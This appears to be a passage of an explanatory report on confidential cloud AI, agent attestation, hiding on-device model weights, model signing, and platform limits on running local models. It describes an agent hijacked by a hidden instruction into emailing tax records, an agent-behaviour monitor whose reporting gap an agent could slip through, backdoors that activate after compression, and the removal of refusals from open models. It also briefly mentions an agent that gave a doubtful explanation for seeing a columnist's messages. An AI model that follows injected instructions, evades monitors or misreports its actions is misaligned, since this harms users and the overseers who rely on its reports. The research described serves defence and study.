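Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the PCC software on iPhones and Macs and used it to send their own requests. They confirmed that the devices follow the published protocol. They also found that PCC's answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is limited evidence that the servers store nothing, since a server could keep a copy of an email without ever using it in an answer.

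Researchers can download the server software and run it on a Mac in an environment that Apple provides. But Apple publishes only part of the source code, and outsiders can't compile it to confirm that it produces the programs Apple runs. They have to work from compiled programs that lack function names, so working out what each part does is slow.

The study found several differences between the way PCC handles tokens and what the documents describe:

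- "One-time" tokens worked between two and five times.
- PCC accepted tokens from another Mac that didn't match the rest of the request, although Apple's documentation said it would check.
- The servers skipped a signature check that was present in the published source code.

These flaws mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service and don't expose anyone's email. Another finding affects privacy more directly. The phone stores an extra value with its tokens, and someone who had both could work out which requests came from the same device. Apple limits the danger by giving all the necessary pieces only to the server that handles the request. After Dittmar and colleagues reported the problems, Apple clarified its documentation but didn't change the protocol.

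Published source code isn't enough to establish how a live service behaves. Here, the code contained the signature check, but only an experiment revealed that the service skipped it.

Users can't easily tell when they are relying on PCC. The device switches between local models and PCC in the background, and the researchers found no setting to use only local models. On the version of macOS they tested, proofreading a text ran on the Mac, while summarising an email used PCC.

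### The move to Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to servers with NVIDIA graphics processors in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says these servers handle the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use. Apple's own servers continue to run other requests.

The new servers use isolation features built into Intel's and NVIDIA's processors, along with Google's Titan security chip. Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple also records all the Google hardware in the system in a public-style ledger that nobody can alter undetected.

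For any component that could leak users' data, the attestation must rest on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. A forger would then have to defeat both, whereas Apple provides the only root on the original servers. But the system now depends on hardware and low-level software from several more companies. Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can examine part of the system, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

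Apple said that the Google servers would get the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview. It promised to publish all the software, update its security guide and give researchers access to live servers. The tests by Dittmar and colleagues ended in March, so they do not cover these machines.

In the Apple forum thread *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked how users could find out where PCC had processed a given request. A company with rules about where its data may go would need this information, but a list of approved software doesn't provide it.

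### Google's Private AI Compute

Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It also uses isolated servers, deletes data after each session and hides the user's internet address behind relays run by other companies.

The main difference is who checks the attestation. With PCC, the user's phone compares each server's measurements with the public log. In Google's design, a central Google system checks the server, which can then use a key that the phone already trusts (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, 2025). The phone therefore relies on Google to do the check properly. Google says in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) that it publishes hashes of the server software and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

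Anderson and colleagues work for NCC Group, a security company that Google hired to review the system. Ten consultants spent a combined 100 working days on the review. They concluded that the design protects users well against rogue employees, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to expose users' data. They consider this unavoidable, because whoever designs the chips could design them to copy the data that passes through them. The same reasoning applies to Apple's chips.

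### Can an agent prove which agent it is?

The operator of a service might want to know which agent sent a request, which model the agent runs and what the user has allowed it to do. Usually the service gets only a token or key that the agent found on the user's computer, and anyone who copies that credential can use it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines.

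Ganesan proposes keeping the keys in hardware such as a TPM, with a different key for each agent and service. The agent never handles a key and has to go through a separate program, the authenticator, which signs only what the user has allowed. The user sets the limits in advance by signing a mandate with a passkey, the fingerprint or face login that many websites now accept. The invoice agent's mandate might allow it to send email through one provider until Friday, with the user's approval for each message.

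For each request, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a statement giving the action, the service's address and whether a person approved the action. The address comes from the network connection, not from the model, so a hidden instruction can't get the agent to log in to an attacker's copy of a site. The authenticator also records these actions in a signed log that the agent can't alter. Such a log would be much better evidence than the explanation Muse gave for having seen a columnist's messages.

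Nobody has built the full system yet, and its hardware wouldn't prove which program asked for a signature. Most desktop operating systems can't attest to this either, so the authenticator relies on a software check that an attacker with administrator access can defeat. The service could verify that the key was in a particular computer, but would have weaker evidence that the right agent had used it.

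Other proposals try to identify the model and the policy. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026), an individual proposal rather than an agreed standard, defines a report with fields for hashes of the model's weights and input policy, and for the services the agent may call. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the report can give only the model's name, which the service has to compare with a statement from the provider. The policy's hash shows only which document the agent has, not whether anything enforces it.

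An agent can change much faster than an operating system. Its model, tools and prompt can all change while the measured program stays the same, according to a draft on secure connections from the IETF, which sets many internet standards. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation that checks all three before an agent runs. It checks only when a request first arrives, so it doesn't check any agent that takes over the request later.

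Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a working prototype for a narrower purpose. Someone who talks to another person's agent online can't tell whether it really uses the safety filter its developer advertises. The researchers ran an OpenClaw agent and an open-source filter in a trusted execution environment on Amazon's servers. For each answer, the environment signs a report containing two hashes:

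```
m = hash(filter and the program around it)
d = hash(user's request, agent's answer)
```

The user can compute both hashes and compare them with the attestation report. The agent's prompt stays private because neither hash includes it. The check caught all 210 simulated attempts to tamper with the filter, the report or the answer. Running inside the protected environment made the agent and filter 25% to 38% slower, and the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one.

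One of the filters Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, so a user could receive a valid proof that the filter had run along with an answer it should have stopped. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and find ways around it. For these reasons, the researchers say that nobody should advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

None of these systems alone would reveal that the invoice agent had been fooled. It could be the right program and model, with a valid mandate, and still email the tax records if the mandate allowed it to send email without approval. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call this a hijacked authorised agent and propose attesting an agent's behaviour as well as its identity. Their prototype for supercomputers, AEGIS, monitors an agent's system calls, compares them with the limits of its task and can suspend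 or stop the job.

AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in the researchers' tests. The task limits alone caught 75% of attacks, and patterns from known attacks caught the rest. But AEGIS reported on the agent's behaviour once a second, so an agent could send an email between reports.

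## Can a device keep a model's weights secret from its owner?

A company can keep a model's weights secret on its own servers because customers receive only the answers. On a phone or laptop, readable weights have to be in the device's memory whenever the model runs, and the owner controls the device. The company can use attestation to check what software is running before it sends the weights, but it needs another mechanism to hide them afterwards.

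### Why developers hide weights

Developers want to keep a model's weights secret mainly because a model can cost millions of dollars to train, and a competitor who copies the file gets it without paying for the training.

Stolen weights also make a model easier to attack. An attacker can study it privately and calculate which small changes to a photo or a sentence will produce a wrong answer. This matters most when the model is used for security, such as in a bank's app that checks whether the camera is pointed at a live person or a photograph. Weights can also reveal whether a particular record, such as a medical or financial one, was in the training data.

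Makers of chat models also worry about misuse. They train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. But someone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, and the maker can't recall the altered copy.

The table lists the ways to protect weights, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Protection | Who can still read the weights | Main cost |
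|---|---|---|
| None: the app contains a plain file | Anyone who downloads the app | None |
| Encrypted file, decrypted in the app's ordinary memory | An owner or malware able to inspect that memory | A delay when the app loads the model |
| Decryption in protected memory, with much of the arithmetic done outside it | Nobody reads all of them directly, but attackers have often built close copies from what is exposed | Extra work to move and restore data |
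| The whole model runs in protected memory | Someone who breaks the protection or attacks the hardware | Memory taken from other apps, and a slower start |

### Plain and encrypted files

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), the first large survey, examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores. It found 1,468 apps that ran machine-learning models on the phone, and 602 of those (41%) didn't encrypt them. Anyone could copy the unencrypted models from the apps' installation packages.

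Encryption protects a model file in storage, but the app must decrypt the weights before using them. In one study, researchers built a simple tool to look for decrypted models in the memory of apps running on their own phones. They got the models running in 29 apps and recovered them from 18. Many developers had bought the same models from the same suppliers, so the weakness affected 347 apps. Some developers had encrypted their models several times, which didn't help because a readable copy still ended up in memory.

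Most of those models were small and did tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. Later studies also found weak protection. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found that developers had disguised only 10.63% of the models in the iPhone apps it examined. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), the newer extraction tool DeMistify could run 82.73% of the models it was tested on. These studies measured different things, so they don't show whether protection has improved since 2020.

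Developers can also scramble a model or tie it to one app. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for on-device AI, describes a scrambling system that reduced the share of weights an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52% but used 28.1% more memory. Scrambling has a basic limit, because the model must reconstruct the real values somewhere while it runs to give the right answers. MMGuard makes a model work only with the right app. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added about half a second to start-up, but it relies on code in the app, which the phone's owner can alter.

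### Hiding part of a model

A trusted execution environment can hide decrypted weights even from an owner who has taken full control of the operating system. But these environments often have little memory and no access to the GPU, because they were designed for small jobs such as storing keys. According to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), running a whole model inside one can make it up to 50 times slower.

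Researchers therefore tried protecting only the most sensitive parts of the model and running the rest on the GPU. Zhang and colleagues tested five kinds of scheme that protected different parts. Their attacker could see the exposed parts, use public models and query the protected model a limited number of times. The attacker's copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made when the whole model was hidden. Copies made with no protection were 4.24 times as accurate, so the schemes did very little to prevent theft.

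The schemes failed largely because developers usually start with a public model and train it further on private data, which changes weights throughout. The exposed parts therefore contain some of the private training, and an attacker can use the public model to help reconstruct the rest. Zhang and colleagues proposed leaving the public model unchanged and putting all the private training into small additions that fit in protected memory. In their tests, this was as secure as hiding the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial schemes. However, the developer has to design the model this way before training it.

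Other schemes give the GPU disguised weights. If X is the data entering a layer and W is the layer's real weights, the steps are:

```
protected memory:   W' = disguise(W)
GPU:                Y' = X × W'
protected memory:   Y  = undo(Y')       which equals X × W
```

Adding a random number to every weight would hide W well, but to undo this, the protected environment would have to multiply X by all those random numbers, which is as much work as the original calculation. Designers therefore use disguises that are quick to undo, such as reordering or rescaling the columns of W, but these leave patterns behind.

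In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked five published methods of disguising a model's weights and defeated all of them. Their copies of the protected models averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for an attacker who had the real weights and 62.5% for one who saw no weights. They tested models of up to 1.5 billion weights on classification tasks, and the attacker knew which public model the developer had started from.

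Many designers regularly change how they disguise the weights to limit what an attacker can learn. Zhou and colleagues found that this can make theft easier, because the attacker can compare several disguised versions of the same weights. Their own stronger disguise reduced the stolen copies' accuracy to 62.2%, but they tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim it would resist a new one.

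That caution seems wise. Researchers designed ArrowCloak, one of the five schemes, to resist an earlier attack, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports a separate way to break it. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) traces another weakness to the protected environment reusing a small set of secret random values to save time. Each design gains speed by doing less work in protected memory, and attackers have repeatedly exploited that.

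### Running the whole model in protected memory

Arm's TrustZone, which is common on phones, divides the processor into a "normal world" for the operating system and apps and a "secure world" whose memory the normal world can't read. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran entire language models in the secure world.

In a simple design, the researchers' test board took over 11 seconds to prepare memory for an 8-gigabyte model and to load and decrypt its weights. It then took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt, because the secure world could use only the CPU.

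TZ-LLM loads the weights in the order the model uses them, so the model can start running before they have all loaded. It also lets the secure world take over the neural processor for short periods. The processor's full driver has over 60,000 lines of code, which would be a lot to trust, so the secure world contains only a driver of about 1,000 lines and the rest stays outside.

With these changes, the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer than in an unprotected version that also loaded its weights from storage. Later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. When the unprotected version already had its weights in memory, the overhead on the first token was as high as 8.5 times, though only 13% to 19% for 512-token prompts.

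Keeping the weights in protected memory would avoid reloading them but leave less memory for everything else. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a phone with 16 gigabytes of memory was using 8.83 gigabytes just after starting up. On their test board, permanently reserving 8 gigabytes for a model cut a database's speed by 43%.

FlexServe lets the ordinary operating system lend memory to the secure world and request its return, but not read it in the meantime. The first token arrived 10.05 times as fast on average as in a simple TrustZone design, and 2.44 times as fast as in an improved one. Other programs kept 97.2% of their normal performance. These results suggest that the speed penalty of 2023 is no longer a good reason to hide only part of a model, at least where the secure world can use the neural processor. But both systems are prototypes on development boards,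 and a phone maker would have to build something similar into its products.

A protected virtual machine is the other option. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) tests a newer Arm design in which even the hypervisor can't read the virtual machine's memory. The model's maker sends the weights only after attestation confirms which software the virtual machine is running. In a simulator, running a model this way took at most 22% more processor instructions. No hardware with the feature existed yet, so real delays could differ. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extends a protected virtual machine to the chips that speed up AI models.

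### What a determined owner could still do

The studies of TZ-LLM, FlexServe and the newer Arm design all exclude physical attacks and side channels (clues such as timing or power use). This omission matters more here than when a phone protects its owner's keys from a distant hacker, because the potential attacker is the owner, who has physical access to the phone. For example, TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so an owner with the right equipment might read the weights from the memory chips.

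Very few owners would try. But if every phone has the same weights, one person who succeeds can publish them for everyone else.

An owner can also use a hidden model's answers to train an imitation, and no form of memory protection prevents this. Imitation usually takes more effort than stealing the weights and gives a worse copy, so researchers consider a model fully protected if its owner can do no better than imitate it.

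Some makers may prefer to prove theft afterwards. They can add a watermark, a small change to the weights that makes the model respond to certain inputs in a recognisable way. Huang and colleagues describe a tool that watermarked the models in 327 of 403 Android apps, though it sometimes reduced accuracy, by up to 12.76 percentage points. A thief may be able to disable the watermark by converting the model to another format.

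### Is this the file the maker released?

An attacker can do harm by altering a model, without stealing it. They could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, and then distribute an app containing the altered model. Protection against such changes is called integrity protection. It doesn't require secrecy, and even models that anyone may download need it.

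Makers can sign their models so that a user's device can detect changes to the file. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the signing software signs a hash of the file, and the device computes the hash again and checks it against the signature.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification applies this method to all the files in a model's folder. NVIDIA signs its published models this way. The signature protects only operators who check it, and according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers load models, operators still have to set up the check on downloaded models by hand.

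Signing only the weights leaves the rest of the release unprotected. A language model usually comes with a template, which arranges the user's words and the developer's instructions in the format the model expects. An attacker who changes the template can change the model's behaviour without touching the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes such an attack and notes that signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent it. Sites that share open models rarely do this.

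Compression causes another problem, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls a "verifiability gap". Compressing a model to fit on a phone produces a new file, which the signature on the original doesn't cover. Whoever compressed the model can sign the new file, but users then have to trust them too. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays dormant in the full model and becomes active after ordinary compression, so careful tests of the original could miss it.

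A valid signature, like an attestation report, identifies a model but doesn't show that the model is safe. The maker could have trained it badly or put in a backdoor.

### Who should be able to look inside?

Moon and colleagues present ASGARD as a defense against what they call "Malicious Device Owners". Some owners want to steal models, but others may want to know whether a model that reads their messages has a backdoor or treats some groups unfairly.

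Researchers can test a hidden model by asking it questions, but they could easily miss a backdoor that responds only to one unusual phrase. Reading the weights gives them more evidence, though they may still miss it. They have also learned a lot from models that developers failed to hide. In one study that Huang and colleagues describe, researchers identified the public models behind Android apps and used them to fool 38 of the 53 apps they tested. Better secrecy would have made those weaknesses harder to exploit, but also harder for anyone outside the company to discover.

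Secrecy can also leave users less sure about their own data. In the design Abdollahi and colleagues tested, a virtual machine fetches the weights from the model's maker over an encrypted connection, which it can use again for updates. The maker can also set an expiry date or a maximum number of uses. Because the virtual machine also receives the user's requests, the user has to trust that it doesn't send them to the maker. The researchers address this by having a third party, trusted by both sides, supply the virtual machine's software. The software is public, so outsiders could examine it even though the weights are secret.

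The protection can also favor the model's maker over its user. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker controls the operating system, FlexServe still hides the weights but can't protect what an ordinary app sends to the model or gets back.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the proposed defences dealt with the theft of intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attacks. About a third of the attack papers concerned inputs designed to fool a model, but none of the defence papers addressed these.

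Makers still have a reasonable commercial case for secrecy, including small companies whose only valuable asset may be one well-trained model. The argument that secrecy protects safety training is weaker for phones. Companies already publish models of this size, such as Google's Gemma 4, so someone who wants a model without refusals can start with one of those. If a model could do something dangerous that no public model can, its maker would be unwise to put it on millions of phones and rely on nobody extracting it.

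Makers could meet some of the demand for inspection without publishing their weights. They could give independent auditors the complete model, including the compressed version that runs on phones, and publish its hash with the auditors' findings. A phone could then attest that it was running the file the auditors examined. Owners would still depend on the auditors' skill and independence, so it would matter a great deal whether the maker alone chose them.

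## What stands in the way of running your own model on your own device?

Many developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, so the device doesn't need to keep those weights secret from its owner. The owner still needs a device that will run the model. Most desktops will, but phones limit every app to protect the battery and other apps, and those limits are tight for a program that needs several gigabytes of memory and long stretches of processor time.

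### The same model on a desktop and a phone

Suppose someone wants to total their invoices without sending them to any company. On a desktop, they download a compressed model with 8 billion weights, which takes up about 5 gigabytes, and llama.cpp, a free program that runs models. Then they type a command like this:

```
llama-cli -m model.gguf -p "Total these invoices: ..."
```

The operating system treats the weights as an ordinary file and llama.cpp as an ordinary program. The program can take most of the free memory, use the GPU through its standard driver and run all night. Windows or macOS may warn that the program comes from an unrecognised developer, but the owner of a personal machine can override the warning.

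On a phone, the same person meets more obstacles:

| Limit | Desktop | Phone | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for one program | Most of what is free | A cap for each app | The phone's other apps, but built-in models avoid the cap |
| Work in the background | Few limits | Paused or rationed | Battery life |
| Neural processor | Available through developer tools | Open on iPhones, newer and narrower on Google's Pixels | On Pixels, Google's own features until recently |
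| Downloads inside an app | Anything | Weights, but not new program code | Security and the store's control |
| Installing the app | A warning at most | A store, or extra steps | Security and the platform owner's control |
| Replacing the operating system | Usually possible | Impossible on iPhones, possible on some Android phones | Security against thieves and malware |

### How much memory an app can have

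iOS sets a memory ceiling for each app and shuts down an app that goes over it. In the Apple forum thread *iPhone app memory limit seems capped to 6GB*, a developer measured a ceiling of about 6 gigabytes on an iPhone with 8 gigabytes of memory and on another with 12. The developer had already added an entitlement that requests more. Apple says this entitlement helps only on some device models, and that an app must still work properly without the extra memory.

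Six gigabytes would hold about 12 billion weights at four bits each, with no memory left to run them. The developer's copy of Gemma 4 used 4.4 gigabytes, which left roughly 1.7 for processing images, video and sound. A full test succeeded only after the developer cut a GPU buffer from 512 megabytes to 64. In another thread, *Metal recommendedMaxWorkingSetSize vs actual RAM on iPhone (LLM load fails)*, a developer couldn't load a 7.32-gigabyte model on an iPhone Air with 12 gigabytes of memory, though models with 7 and 8 billion weights ran. The phone reported that its GPU could work with about 8 gigabytes, so a lower limit on the app's memory would explain the failure.

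Running the model in a web page avoids installing an app but makes the memory problem worse. The thread *WebKit.WebContent killed by jetsam (memorystatus ActiveHard 2048 MB limit)* reports that an iPhone with 12 gigabytes of memory limits a web page's process to 2 gigabytes.

A memory cap on each app is a sensible way to keep one app from crowding out the rest. Whatever its purpose, the cap also gives Apple's built-in model an advantage, because an app that calls that model doesn't load the weights into its own memory, so they don't count towards its cap. The identical cap on the 8- and 12-gigabyte phones is harder to justify, since the larger phone has more memory to spare. Apple may be keeping the extra memory for its own models, or it may not have raised an old limit. The developer recalled that 12-gigabyte iPads gave apps more, which is weak evidence against the first explanation because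 iPads also run Apple's models.

Android 17 introduced caps on how much memory an app can use, based on the phone's total memory. Google's *Preparing your app for broader memory limits* explains that when an app reaches its cap, Android compresses some of the app's memory, which slows it down. If the app keeps growing, Android shuts it down. The caps began on Pixel phones, and other manufacturers will adopt them over the coming year on phones with from 4 to more than 16 gigabytes of memory. Google's reasons are that apps that use too much memory slow the whole phone and that rising memory prices have stopped manufacturers from adding more.

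According to Google's *Behavior changes*, the caps target memory leaks and other outliers. A language model is certainly an outlier, but how badly the caps will affect one is hard to predict. When Android shuts an app down for exceeding its cap, it records "MemoryLimiter:AnonSwap", which suggests that the cap counts anonymous memory (memory a program fills itself) but not data mapped directly from a file. llama.cpp normally maps a model's weights from a file, so much of a model running on the CPU might not count toward the cap, though a copy made for the GPU might.

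From February 2027, Google may make apps that exceed the memory limits harder to find on Google Play, or refuse to publish them. Android Authority's *Google's upcoming app memory limits could help budget phones run smoothly* (2026) found it unclear how this will apply to apps that run local models.

### What happens when the user switches apps

The invoice job keeps running on a desktop while the user reads the news, but iOS normally suspends an app soon after the user leaves it. Apple calls energy the most fundamental constraint on background work, which is convincing here because a language model keeps the processor busy for as long as it generates text.

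Developers can ask for an exception. In the thread *Deployments and Entitemments ability*, an Apple engineer directs them to the system's framework for background tasks and adds that a model using the GPU may need a further entitlement. When Apple introduced background GPU access in iOS 26, it worked only on iPads with an M3 chip or better, and not on iPhones.

The Neural Engine, Apple's processor for neural networks, was more accessible. A developer reports in *Is Core AI capable of submitting Neural Engine requests in the background?* that background requests worked reliably on iOS 26 but failed in the first test version of iOS 27. The failure may have been an ordinary early bug.

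Apple also limits apps' use of its own built-in model. According to *WWDC26*, the developer Gubarenko's notes from an Apple question-and-answer session, a background request to the model either runs or doesn't, and an app that has made too many requests may have to try again. In *On Performance & Backgrounding*, another developer asked how to stop Apple's own AI features from displacing an app's request. An Apple engineer replied that the system manages requests according to conditions such as heat, and that developers can't influence this. The limits therefore seem to reflect real energy constraints, but outsiders can't check whether they also apply to Apple's own features.

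### Who can use the neural processor

An outside model that can't use the phone's efficient neural processor drains the battery faster than the built-in one and seems worse than it is.

Developers can currently run their own models on Apple devices through Core AI, a framework introduced in June 2026. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* says that the framework adapts a developer's model to the chip and gives the developer close control over memory. Siri also runs on Core AI, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026). This is good evidence that outside models get much the same software as Siri, but it doesn't show that they get the same priority.

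Android phones use neural processors from several chipmakers, each with its own tools. Google's LiteRT framework gives developers a single way to use them. In January 2026, Google moved its newer hardware acceleration into LiteRT's production version (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026, *LiteRT*). Google's *Unlocking Peak Performance on Qualcomm NPU with LiteRT* and *MediaTek NPU and LiteRT* describe how the framework connects to Qualcomm and MediaTek chips. People who don't write software can try selected Gemma models on a neural processor through the AI Edge Gallery app, according to Google's *Building real-world on-device AI with LiteRT and NPU*.

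Google was slower to open its own chip to developers. Pixel phones already used the chip's accelerator for features such as call notes and voice translation, but the developer kit was limited to an experimental access programme until May 2026, when Google moved it to a public beta. The beta supports only the Pixel 10 family, and developers must sign up before they can use a curated set of open models or compile others for the chip.

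This is the clearest case of a limit that favoured the platform's own AI. Neither battery life nor security explains why Google's features could use an efficient processor while other companies' apps had to use a less efficient one. The delay may not have been deliberate, since a public developer kit takes work to build and support. The European Commission proposed that Google give outside developers the hardware access to run local models "with high levels of performance, availability and responsiveness", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini*.

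On Windows, developers can use Microsoft's Windows ML, which supplies the right software for each chipmaker's processor. LiteRT also runs on PCs through OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, according to daily.dev's *Building real world on device AI with LiteRT and NPU*. For llama.cpp, a GPU is usually easier to use than a neural processor, because neural processors often need a specially converted model.

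### Outside models in Apple's framework

The outside models that Apple's Foundation Models framework has accepted since iOS 27 can run on the device as well as on a server, as Webb (2026), in *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework*, explains. Apple's *Intégrez un fournisseur de LLM au framework Foundation Models*, the page for the same talk, includes sample code. In simplified form, a developer chooses one of these:

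```
model = SystemLanguageModel()                         Apple's built-in model
model = CoreAILanguageModel(file)                     the developer's own model
model = MLXLanguageModel("mlx-community/my-model")    an open model
```

The rest of the app stays the same:

```
session = LanguageModelSession(model)
answer  = session.respond("Total these invoices: ...")
```

The third choice uses MLX, Apple's open-source software for running models, and downloads the weights by name from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Apple publishes the connectors for Core AI and MLX as open source.

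Anyone can write a connector for another model. One part of the connector describes what the model can do, such as call tools. The other part, the executor, runs the model. It loads the weights, rewrites the conversation in the format the model expects, and sends each piece of the answer back to the app. Apps can then use the model much as they use Apple's.

This makes it far easier for a developer to switch from Apple's model, but the memory ceiling still applies, and apps that use the same outside model can't share one copy of it as they do with Apple's. The developer also chooses the model, so users can run their own only if someone has written an app that lets them.

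It is also unclear whether the change extends beyond the app. In the thread *Foundation Models framework*, a developer asked whether Siri could use an outside model for system actions. An Apple engineer answered only by pointing to Webb's talk, which is about models inside apps. So a person can use an open model to total invoices in one app, but can't count on replacing Siri with it.

### Getting the app onto the phone

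Apple's store rules forbid apps to download code that adds or changes features, and Google Play has a similar rule for executable code. Without these rules, a harmless app could pass review and then download malware. Weights are data, so the rules let an app download them, as Apple's MLX example does. The rules become an obstacle when a new model has a design that the app can't yet run. A desktop user can download a new version of llama.cpp within minutes, but an iPhone user has to wait for the developer to update the app and for Apple to approve the update.

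An iPhone owner can also compile an app on a Mac and install it directly. With a free Apple developer account, the app stops working after seven days and the owner has to sign it again. Security seems a poor justification for this limit, since the same person signs the app each time. The limit does stop free accounts from becoming a way around the App Store.

Android has let people install apps from anywhere, which many call sideloading. Google is now restricting this through developer verification, which requires developers to prove their identity to Google and register their apps. The requirement took effect at participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026. According to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), it will start expanding to every country in January 2027, beginning with seven distributors, including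 Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and reaching every source of apps over several months.

The rule covers certified devices, which come with Google's services. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, puts these at more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). The rule also applies to phones running versions as old as Android 7.

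Google says that registered apps already account for over 99% of installations. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification. Experienced users can still install an unregistered app, but Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, describes a lengthy procedure:

1. Open Android's developer options and turn on apps from unverified developers.
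2. Confirm the phone's PIN or a fingerprint, and that nobody is applying pressure.
3. Restart the phone.
4. Wait 24 hours.
5. Return to the setting and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

Google's *Android developer verification* explains that each step targets scams in which a caller frightens someone into installing malware. Restarting the phone ends the call and any remote access, and the wait gives the victim time to think or ask for help. These steps suit their purpose much better than most permission prompts do, and the owner normally goes through them only once.

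Google's figures are less precise. It cites an estimate that scams of every kind cost consumers $442 billion in a year. It also says that malware is 90 times as common in sideloaded sources as on Google Play, according to daily.dev's *Android developer verification*. That comparison shows that sideloading is riskier, but it doesn't show how much of the risk would disappear if Google knew the developers' names.

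The campaign group Keep Android Open objects that developers will have to accept Google's contract, pay and hand over identification to reach people who may have no other dealings with Google. It also says the rule has "no opt-out", which is wrong because the procedure above is one. But its broader complaint still holds, because a developer who wants to stay anonymous will lose most potential users, since few people will wait a day to try an unknown developer's app.

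Verification is more an inconvenience than a barrier to running local models. Google registers the app and its developer, and a registered app can load any weights its user chooses. Someone who compiles llama.cpp for their own phone can also install it from a computer with the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool. Google's *Android developer verification* confirms that this tool will still accept unregistered apps. Verification gives Google more say over who can distribute any kind of app, but it doesn't noticeably favour Gemini over other models.

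An owner could escape all these rules by replacing the operating system. PCs generally allow this, iPhones don't, and Android phones vary. Locked start-up software stops a thief or malware from installing an altered system. But an owner who unlocks an Android phone to run models freely may lose Gemini Nano and any banking app that relies on attestation.

### Should an operating system refuse some models?

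These limits all restrict local models as a side effect. A government could also ask platform owners to restrict local models deliberately, to protect the public.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for signs of misuse, suspend an account, add a filter overnight or withdraw the model. It can do none of this when the model runs on a stranger's laptop. The model's built-in refusals can also be removed. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found that a single pattern of internal activity governed refusal in each of the 13 open chat models they examined. Erasing this pattern required no retraining and made the models answer harmful requests, with little damage to their other abilities.

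If a future model that fits on a laptop could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, that would be a strong argument for restrictions. Stopping even a few such people might be worth a lot of inconvenience to everyone else.

Existing law mostly regulates companies and other organisations. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that release models and on organisations that use them, and it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. American export rules restrict which advanced chips companies may sell abroad. Neither requires an operating system to check what its owner runs. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks of published model weights but not to restrict the weights yet.

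Some bills could apply to users themselves. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology into the United States, which could have covered downloading a Chinese model's weights. A British government bill of the same year included an offence of possessing an AI model made to generate sexual images of children. Both bills relied on prosecuting people and gave the operating system no role.

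Technical enforcement could be a list of approved models, a requirement that every model carry a recognised signature, or a limit built into the chip. For phones and PCs, these are more ideas than worked-out plans. The chip proposals are the most developed, but they concern other machines. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues, considered making powerful exported chips, of the kind found in data centres, stop working without a renewed licence or preventing them from connecting into large clusters. A limit on clusters would not affect a model that runs on one laptop.

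### Would it work?

If a government banned a model and told platform owners to block it, the simplest method would be for the operating system to compute each model file's hash and compare it with a list of banned hashes. But changing one weight slightly, or converting the file to another format, would change the hash and leave the model's answers practically the same.

The operating system could instead refuse every model without an approved signature. It would then have to recognise model files, but the owner can rename a weights file or split it into pieces. If the check happens only when a program uses the system's official AI service, a program such as llama.cpp can avoid it by reading the weights like any other file and doing the arithmetic itself.

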